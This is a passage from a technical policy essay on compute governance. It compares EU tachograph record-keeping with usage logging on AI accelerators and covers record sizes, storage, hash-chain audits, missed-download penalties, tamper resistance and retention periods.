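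*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) also finds that current accelerators offer little trustworthy data about their own use. It explores whether timing and memory measurements could provide evidence of activity even if an inspector trusts neither the accelerator nor its host server.

Ansari says on-chip metering needs research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to build it. Sufficiently widespread use would take another four years. If work had started when that paper appeared in April 2026, use would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The FlexHEG study mentions an existing prototype, but the prototype uses detailed power measurements, which are easier to add to existing hardware than a new counter inside the chip.

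### How large are the records?

A 64-byte record has room for a fairly useful summary. It could hold the time (8 bytes), a session identifier (16) and an operation count (12), plus three 8-byte counters for busy time, traffic and energy. That leaves 4 bytes for warnings. Digital signatures would take extra space, but one signature could cover a whole day's records.

Weights are much larger. A trillion-parameter model stored at 2 bytes per parameter takes up 2 TB, while a typical digest of it takes 32 bytes. The table assumes that 100 accelerators share the model equally, so each snapshot copies 20 GB from one accelerator. It uses Shavit's rate of one snapshot every ten days.

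| Record | One accelerator, one year | 100,000 accelerators, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Weight digests | 1.2 KB | 117 MB |
| 64 bytes an hour | 0.56 MB | 56 GB |
| 64 bytes a minute | 33.6 MB | 3.4 TB |
| 64 bytes a second | 2.0 GB | 202 TB |
| Kernel log | 315 GB | 31.5 PB |
| Copies of weights | 730 GB | 73 PB |
| Digests of data-centre traffic, upper bound | 2 TB | 200 PB |
| Data-centre traffic itself, upper bound | 12.6 TB | 1,260 PB |

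A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 TB. The two traffic figures come from Cankaya and colleagues, who deliberately assume very inefficient storage. In their example, every accelerator produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and each token travels in its own packet of about 200 bytes with its own 32-byte digest. One digest for every 100 packets would cut the 200 PB to 2 PB.

These figures cover only traffic between the data centre and the outside world. The direct link between H100 chips can carry 900 GB a second, which would fill a 28 TB disk in 31 seconds. Storing all the traffic between chips is therefore impractical, so proposed schemes keep random samples or digests instead.

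Hourly records may be frequent enough for a rule based on total operations. 100,000 H100s, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 28 hours at full speed to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A real run would take longer, because chips rarely work at full speed. More frequent records would mainly help inspectors infer the type of work from its pattern over time.

### Where could the accelerator keep them?

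Usage data could be kept in fuses or protected memory on the chip, in flash memory on the circuit board, or on the host server's disks. O'Gara and colleagues describe what all of these except the disks would have to do, but give no sizes or endurance figures. The table therefore shows how long a given amount of memory would last one accelerator, whichever component provides it.

| Memory | One record an hour | One a minute | One a second | Kernel log |
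|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 1.8 years | 11 days | 4.3 hours | 100 seconds |
| 1 GB | Over 1,000 years | 30 years | 6 months | 28 hours |
| 100 GB | Over 1,000 years | Over 1,000 years | 50 years | 116 days |

A fuse is a tiny link on the chip that the device can burn once and never restore. This makes a counter hard to turn back, but each fuse stores only one bit. A year of hourly 64-byte records would need about 4.5 million fuses. Counting only the hours in use, with one fuse per hour, would need up to 8,760 a year. O'Gara and colleagues consider fuses practical only for rare events, such as activating a licence.

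Protected memory keeps its contents without power, and only a designated security component can read or change it. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the memory where existing chips store their settings comes close to this, but memory for usage records would need to be rewritten more often and be more secure.

The accelerator could keep its log in ordinary flash and only a 32-byte digest of the log in protected memory. If somebody edited the log, it would no longer match the digest. The FlexHEG study would likewise use a secure memory to detect changes to a larger, less trusted one. Somebody with physical access could still destroy the flash, and the digest would then show that records are missing but could not restore them.

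Flash memory on the board also keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out with repeated rewriting. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping a frequently updated counter in ordinary working memory and copying it to flash every hour. A capacitor would supply enough power to save the latest value if the electricity failed. Without the capacitor, an operator could run the chip for 59 minutes, cut the power before the hourly save, and repeat this all day without raising the stored count.

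Wear is a bigger problem for a counter than for a log. Suppose each location in the flash can survive 100,000 rewrites. A counter that rewrites the same location every second would wear it out in 28 hours, while one that saves hourly would take 11 years. A log spreads the wear because each new record goes into the next free space. With one record a second and 1 GB of flash, the log would return to the same location about twice a year, if the device groups records into larger blocks before writing them.

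The FlexHEG study calls for a security processor with enough non-volatile memory "to store months of logs locally". At the study's rate for kernel logs, 90 days would take 78 GB. The processor could sit on a network card or a plug-in device, so the size of the accelerator chip doesn't limit how much memory it can have.

The host server's disks have the most space but the least protection, because the operator controls them. Cankaya and colleagues price a 28 TB disk at about €500 in early 2026. One such disk could hold 11 years of kernel logs from eight accelerators, or almost five years of their weight copies. The operator could delete any of this, so the inspector would need digests stored where the operator cannot change them.

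### What would an archive cost?

If each accelerator produced one 64-byte record a minute, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 3.4 TB a year. A single 28 TB disk could hold eight years of these records, and the disks for three copies at separate sites would cost €1,500. At one record a second, a year's data would fit on eight disks, which would cost €4,000.

An owner of this size could still afford to store the larger records. A year of kernel logs would need about 1,130 disks, costing about €560,000. Storing copies of the weights would cost about €1.3 million under the same assumptions. A year of data-centre traffic would need 45,000 disks, costing €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of a data centre with 100,000 accelerators.

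These amounts cover only the disks, and an archive also needs servers, electricity, spare capacity and staff. Even if the kernel archive cost ten times as much as its disks, it would cost only about €56 per accelerator for each year of records.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to a large archive than cost. Detailed logs could reveal how a company trains its models, and stored traffic includes its customers' requests. The FlexHEG study suggests keeping logs on site unless an incident requires an investigation, or giving regulators access only after a delay. It also notes that keeping old logs would let inspectors search them again with better software and find violations they missed the first time.

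### Which records need a download duty?

Lack of memory is a weak reason to require downloads of simple usage records. O'Gara and colleagues assume an accelerator works for about three years. Over that time, it would produce 1.7 MB of records at one an hour, 101 MB at one a minute or 6.1 GB at one a second. Weight digests would add less than 4 KB. Fuses or a very small protected memory could not hold most of these logs, but a few gigabytes of flash could hold the hourly or per-minute log, and 8 GB would be enough for the per-second log too.

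Kernel logs are the closest match to tachograph data. An accelerator with 100 GB of memory would begin to overwrite its oldest log entries after 116 days, so someone would have to copy them before then. A device with only 1 GB would need its logs copied at least every 28 hours, so an automatic connection to the host server would be more practical than a scheduled download.

Copies of weights and complete traffic records are too large to keep on the accelerator until the next download. The system would have to send them to outside storage as it creates them, so a maximum interval between downloads would add little. The law would instead need to require continuous transfer and a retention period.

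Hardware failures are a separate reason to copy even the smallest logs. Cankaya and colleagues use data from Meta's training of Llama 3, where 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would have about 48 a day. Many of these failures would leave the stored records intact, but an accelerator that fails completely could lose up to three years of records if nobody has copied them.

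## Which parts of the tachograph scheme would work for accelerators?

The rules about memory and copying would transfer well to accelerators, but much of the protection against cheating would not. An accelerator has no driver card carried by a separate person, and officers cannot stop it for a roadside check. Cryptography can partly compensate by showing that records are missing, but it cannot restore them.

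No published work appears to compare AI chips with tachographs, so the comparison here is untested. The closest is in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which compares an AI agent's own action records to a crew's logbook and proposes adding evidence from secure hardware that would work like an aircraft's flight recorder. According to the paper, people trust a flight recorder because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it, so the crew control neither step. The tachograph is a better model for routine usage records because the regulated company copies the data itself and keeps the archive.

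### Matching the parts

| Tachograph scheme | Nearest counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle unit | Usage log on the accelerator or on a security processor beside it | Well |
| Motion sensor | Counters for operations, data traffic and energy | Well for the amount of work, poorly for its purpose |
| Activity selected by the driver | Owner's statement of what each job was for | Well, with the same weakness |
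| Operator | Data-centre owner | Well, unless the owner rents out the chips |
| Company card | Key that lets an authorised reader copy the log | Well |
| Inspector with a control card | Auditor with a separate key | Well within one country |
| Seals and approved workshops | Tamper-evident casing and approved repairers | Partly |
| Driver card | None ready | Poorly |
| Roadside check | None | Poorly |

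A tachograph cannot detect what a parked driver is doing, and an accelerator's counters would have a similar limit. They can show that a chip performed 10²⁰ operations on Tuesday, but not whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions. The owner would have to state which it was, and an auditor would need other evidence to check the statement.

The tachograph's access rights are easier to copy. The owner's key would let the owner read and copy the log but not edit it, and the auditor's key would open the log without the owner's help. Cloud companies would also need something like the company lock, so that a customer could see the records of its own jobs but not those of the previous customer.

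### Who could hold the second copy?

The driver card gives another person a copy of the record and adds up a driver's hours across several trucks. A scheme for accelerators needs both functions. A developer could split a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations equally between three cloud companies, and each would see only 4 × 10²⁴, well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. According to Ansari, cloud companies' existing records do not extend across providers.

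Cloud billing is the most developed candidate. The four vendors examined in *Beyond Training* (2026) all record the number of input and output tokens for each request to a model. The customer receives this record with the answer, and the vendor uses it for billing and keeps it in its logs. The vendor and customer have opposite interests in the bill, so neither would readily accept an error in the other's favour.

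But these records cover requests to finished models, not training. For rented accelerators, cloud companies also record chip-hours, which would be more useful to an auditor. Neither kind of bill helps when a laboratory trains a model on its own chips, because the same company is both supplier and customer. Large developers that own data centres are in much the same position as the self-employed driver who holds the card, owns the truck and keeps the archive.

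An electricity supplier's records are a more independent check. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10 MW site with roughly 10,000 H100 accelerators, or about 1 kW each. If the chip logs showed half of them switched off for 28 days, the site should have used up to 3.4 million kWh less than at full load, so an ordinary bill would reveal a false log on that scale.

A small training run would not stand out on a site's electricity bill. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW, or 1.5% of a 10 MW site's capacity. No one has published an estimate of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

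Sensors inside the data centre would give more detail. Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that taps the cluster's network connections and records the traffic for later checking. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, an inspector would estimate the chips' total use from external sensors and check how much of it the declared jobs account for. Suppose the sensors indicate one million chip-hours in a month and the declared jobs account for 970,000. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the undeclared 30,000 chip-hours could have been used for about 10²³ operations, or 1% of the EU threshold.

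These sensors would be stronger evidence than a driver card in one way. A false motion signal corrupts the records on both the card and the vehicle unit, whereas an owner who falsified the chip's counter would also have to falsify the power sensor's reading to match. But someone has to install and protect the sensors, while cloud bills already exist. A national regulator could begin with bills and electricity meters, and leave sensors for agreements between states that do not trust each other.

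### How long would 8 MB last?

Suppose a chip has 8 MB of protected memory for its log and writes one 64-byte record a minute. That comes to 92,160 bytes a day, so the memory holds 86.8 days of records. Under the inequality for missed downloads, a 28-day interval works out as follows:

86.8 ≥ (2 + 1) × 28 + 2.8

An owner who misses two downloads in a row still has 2.8 days after the third falls due before the chip overwrites any uncopied data. This is a larger margin than either driver card has with the same download interval.

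Ten records a minute would change the result completely.

| | One record a minute | Ten records a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Time that 8 MB lasts | 86.8 days | 8.7 days |
| Effect of a 28-day interval | No loss after two missed downloads | About 19 of every 28 days lost |
| Longest interval that allows two missed downloads | 28.9 days | 2.9 days |

At the higher rate, an owner who met every deadline would still lose more than two-thirds of the records. A regulator that asked for finer detail would therefore also have to require more memory or more frequent downloads. Memory of 80 MB would restore the original margin. With 8 MB and an automatic download every day, the owner could miss seven in a row and still have 16 hours left.

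Recording at fixed times has an advantage over recording each change of activity, as the tachograph does, because the owner cannot fill the memory faster by working the chip harder. A log of every program would lack this protection. At an estimated 10 KB a second, it would fill 8 MB in about 13 minutes, and an owner could shorten that to seconds by running thousands of tiny programs. Tamper alarms would need their own memory space for the same reason that records of power interruptions do in a vehicle unit.

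### Checking an archive older than the chip's memory

After three years at one record a minute, the archive should contain about 1.58 million records, of which the chip still holds the newest 125,000. A hash chain lets an auditor check all of them against 40 bytes on the chip: a 32-byte digest and an 8-byte counter. The check works like this:

1. The chip leaves the factory with a known starting digest and a counter at zero.
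2. Each time the chip writes a record, it adds one to the counter and calculates a new digest from the previous digest, the counter and the record. The new digest replaces the old one.
3. The owner copies the records to the archive. Later, the chip overwrites its own copies.
4. The auditor sends the chip a random number. The chip returns that number with the current counter and digest, and signs all three. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.
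5. The auditor's computer repeats the calculation on the archive, starting with record 1. If the archive is complete and unaltered, the computer arrives at the same digest and the same count.

If the owner has changed one operation count from the first month, every digest from that record onwards will be different. If the owner has deleted the last 5,000 records, the calculation will end 5,000 records short of the counter.

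The chip keeps writing records during the audit, so the archive may contain records newer than the signed digest. *IMA Event Log*, in the IMA documentation, describes the usual solution, which is to recalculate the digest from the archived records until it matches the signed one. The auditor leaves any later records for the next check.

Ordinary computers already use this arrangement. IMA, a part of the Linux operating system, records digests of files as the computer uses them, and a small security chip called a TPM protects a running digest of that list. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* describes a similar log of the computer's start-up, which is not trusted on its own but is validated against a digest the TPM protects.

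IMA's list also grows until it takes up too much memory. *IMA Measurements Export and Delete*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a feature that lets a program copy the records elsewhere and then remove them from the kernel's memory. In one version, the kernel deletes the records only after the program confirms, a step that tachographs lack. But the confirmation comes from the computer's own administrator, so it protects against accidents but not dishonesty. The developers added the feature in June 2026, and it appears in a test version of Linux kernel 7.2.

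The counter matters most if the log and its digest sit in ordinary flash memory. Suppose an owner copies the flash on 1 March, runs a forbidden job for ten days and restores the copy. The restored log and digest still match because they were copied together. But the counter in protected memory has risen by one each minute, 14,400 in total, and the owner cannot turn it back. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) proposes this defence for databases on untrusted computers.

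If the chip saved the counter only once an hour to reduce wear, the owner could roll the log back by up to an hour undetected.

To check a single record in a plain chain, an auditor needs all the others. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tree of digests instead. The computer combines the records' digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one digest remains. To prove that a record belongs to the log, the owner supplies the record and one neighbouring digest from each level. In a log of 80 million events, this proof takes 3 KB, while a chain might need 800 MB.

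### What the chain cannot do

A digest cannot restore a deleted record, because it is far shorter than the data it was computed from and many different histories would match it. Crosby and Wallach consider it impractical to stop a dishonest custodian from destroying records, and leave that problem to be handled by keeping extra copies elsewhere.

A gap also damages the evidence on either side of it. If the records for 14 March are gone, the auditor's computer cannot calculate the digest for 15 March from the one for 13 March. The chip can limit the damage by signing its digest and counter at every download. The auditor can then check each stretch between two signatures separately, so a lost day spoils only the stretch that contains it.

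The chip has to produce these intermediate digests itself, because an owner who could choose the starting point for the next check could exclude a month of records they wanted to hide. A different way to shorten the IMA list, discussed in 2025, would have let a program outside the kernel supply the values at which to cut. The kernel developer Mimi Zohar warned that saving values which somebody had "fixed" could whitewash the list.

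The chain protects whatever the chip wrote, true or false. If somebody takes control of the security processor, earlier records remain protected, but the processor can sign false ones from then on. It can also drop the newest records and present an earlier state as the current one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging AI agents, acknowledges that detecting such a rollback requires copies on another machine. For example, an auditor who received a count of 900,000 from the chip yesterday would notice if it reported 890,000 today.

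Someone also has to audit the records. By Crosby and Wallach's definition, a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident. The same applies to tachograph files, whose signatures do little to reveal tampering if no inspector checks the files.

### What should happen when a download is missed?

A tachograph with full memory overwrites its oldest data, and the truck can keep driving. An accelerator could do the same, keep a summary of the old records, or slow down until someone copies them.

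**Overwrite and penalise.** This option never interrupts lawful work. If a network cable breaks, the owner loses some records but the training run continues. It also gives nobody the power to switch off another country's chips. However, an owner may accept the penalty rather than hand over the evidence. Fines on the scale of those for haulage companies would not deter the owner of 100,000 accelerators.

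A better penalty would be to count missing time as work at full speed, so that an owner would gain nothing from losing the records. An isolated fault would have no serious consequences, because ten days without records for one accelerator would add only 8.6 × 10²⁰ operations to the owner's total. The same gap across 100,000 accelerators would add 8.6 × 10²⁵, more than eight times the EU threshold.

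Faults are common enough to need such a rule. At the failure rate in Meta's training of Llama 3, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 1,340 interruptions in 28 days. If each destroyed 28 days of records, the missing work could reach 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. With daily downloads, it would fall to about 1% of the threshold. Frequent copying therefore also protects honest owners, because they would have much less missing work to explain.

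The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the same difficulty for treaties. When a digest fails to match, inspectors cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a random memory error or a software bug. Cheats will take advantage if inspectors excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, but the treaty will collapse if inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation. The essay proposes testing the equipment beforehand, so that both sides know which errors are normal.

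**The chip could keep daily summaries.** Before overwriting a day's 1,440 records, it would add up their operations, busy time and energy in a single 64-byte record. One hundredth of the 8 MB would hold 1,250 of these summaries, enough for more than three years. The vehicle unit similarly condenses a day's power interruptions.

Totals are enough to check a limit on operations, even after a year without downloads. But they don't show how the work varied from minute to minute, which an auditor might need to tell training from other computing. An owner could skip downloads on purpose so that the chip would replace the detailed records with totals. Summaries take little memory and preserve some of the record, but the scheme would also need a penalty for missed downloads. The chip would also have to add each summary to the hash chain, or the owner could replace it later.

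The accelerator could run below full speed until an archive confirms that it has the records. Ansari describes an existing proposal in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, and notes that Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock later. A confirmed download could renew such a licence. In the 8 MB example, the restriction would not need to start until about day 84, which would give the owner time to fix an ordinary fault.

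This is the only option that prevents the loss of records instead of punishing it, but it also creates the greatest dangers. Large training runs often keep thousands of accelerators in step, so one slow chip can hold up all the others. A hacker who blocked the archive could eventually bring down a data centre. If the owner's server sends the confirmation, the owner can falsify it to avoid the restriction. Having the auditor's server send it instead would give the auditor the power to shut down the chips.

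Many governments would not accept a foreign off switch, which Ansari regards as the main objection to remote disablement. Several countries could share control of the switch, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. Slowing accelerators to 1% of their normal speed would not stop a very large owner either. At that speed, 100,000 accelerators that normally perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could still complete 10²⁵ operations in 116 days.

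For a national regulator, it seems best to let accelerators overwrite old records but keep a daily summary, and to assume that they ran at full speed during any gap. This keeps the figure that the threshold depends on, removes the incentive to create gaps and avoids an off switch. Restricting the accelerators' use makes more sense under a treaty whose parties would otherwise have to shut the hardware down.

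### A stronger opponent than a haulage company

An accelerator's protected memory, counter and signing key would have to withstand stronger attacks than a tachograph faces. A haulage company that wants to cheat can buy a device to falsify the motion signal, but a state or a rich laboratory can employ chip designers, open the casing and spend years trying to defeat the protections.

Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's system for protecting programs from the computer's owner. CSIS points out that the draft Chip Security Act did not specify how to verify a chip's location once someone has compromised its secure hardware, or what to do about owners who fake the signals.

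Ansari therefore argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. Tachographs use the same approach. It works only if someone checks the seals, so inspections become more important.

If every chip has its own key, an owner who cuts open a chip's casing and extracts the key can forge only that chip's records, and would have to repeat the work thousands of times to hide a large training run. A software flaw is much more dangerous, because the owner could exploit it across the whole fleet in an afternoon. External power and network sensors would be the main defence against such an attack.

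Accelerators also differ from tachographs in how far states can trust the manufacturer. EU countries accept one another's tachographs because the same law governs their approval and the signatures depend on a common European key. Rival states have no such shared authority. A government might suspect that a foreign chipmaker could forge records or spy on its data centres. If the security processor's design were published, an option Ansari discusses, both sides could examine the circuit, but they would still have to check that the factory had followed the design.

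### Constant connections and commercial secrets

Trucks may be away from the depot for weeks, which is one reason operators need long download intervals. Accelerators in a data centre are normally connected all the time, so they could report far more often. If each of 100,000 chips sent an auditor its 40-byte digest and counter every hour, that would total only 96 MB a day. The owner could then not rewrite anything older than an hour, even after taking control of the chip. Sending the full one-minute records to a second archive would take about 9 GB a day, which is also manageable.

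The download intervals of 28 or 90 days used in road transport would therefore be a poor model for accelerators. The interval should depend on how many days of records an auditor can accept losing. Long intervals would still suit data centres that stay off the internet to protect military work or a model's weights, because an inspector might have to collect the digests in person.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for accelerators than for trucks. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a group that campaigns for chip location checks, chip operators already monitor each accelerator's power use and temperature, and the power data could reveal when a company trains its models. The group uses this to argue that location data are less intrusive. But keeping such figures in-house is less risky for a company than having to hand them to a government or a foreign inspector.

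*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says that any checking scheme must protect users' data and intellectual property, and warns that some versions could give regulators sweeping control over chips. Digests help with both problems. An auditor can hold a digest that fixes the usage history without seeing that history, and ask for particular records only when there is a reason. If the digest comes from a hash tree, the owner can prove that those records are genuine without showing the rest.

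### Resale, and chips that nobody meets on the road

The seller of a used truck downloads the data and closes its company lock before handing over the vehicle. The seller of an accelerator could do the same, but the chip would also sign its digest and counter at the handover, so that the seller's archive ended and the buyer's began at the same record. Without that signature, the buyer would need the seller's full archive to pass a check that starts at record 1.

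The procedure fails when the buyer is outside the system, because a smuggled accelerator might keep a perfect log that no auditor ever reads. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* observes that export controls reach only the first sale, with no oversight of later transfers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell controlled H100 chips.

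Lawful exports raise the same problem. Some researchers estimated that a recent US policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200 accelerators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that such controls will depend on credible auditing once the chips are in China, where the US has little leverage. Renting chips through the cloud avoids much of this problem because the provider keeps the hardware and can see how much each customer uses.

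Location checks would help track exported chips. A server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond cannot be more than 150 km from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method cannot find a chip that its owner keeps offline, although the failure to reply would be a reason to investigate.

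Roadside checks have no real equivalent for accelerators. Trucks have to use public roads, where an officer can discover a vehicle without a tachograph or a company unknown to the authorities, whereas accelerators stay in private buildings. An auditor could send random electronic challenges to registered chips and visit known data centres at short notice, but neither measure would reveal an unregistered site.

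Finding such sites is hard. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the facilities for only 15% of the total, in a search limited to large sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could hold nearly 10,000 H100s, which at full speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. Usage records cannot close this gap because they cover only declared chips. Closing it would take a register that tracks chips from the factory onwards.

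### Misuse that comes to light late

A 12-month archive suits driving offences, which inspectors can recognise as soon as they see the record. The harm from an AI model may appear long after it was trained. Suppose a company trains a model in January 2027, releases it in October and learns in March 2028 that criminals have used it to attack a hospital. Under a 12-month rule, the company could already have deleted the records of the training run.

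Five years would be more sensible for simple records, since one large disk can hold five years of records from 100,000 accelerators at one record a minute. Detailed logs are bulkier and more sensitive, so a regulator might let owners delete them sooner and keep only the totals. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an owner delete the agreed records and prove that nothing else was removed.

The archive would also outlast the accelerator, which may be in service for only three years. When the owner scraps the accelerator, the protected digest and counter are lost. The last step before disposal should therefore be a final download and a signed digest, with a copy for the auditor. Otherwise nobody could tell in year five whether the archive was still complete.
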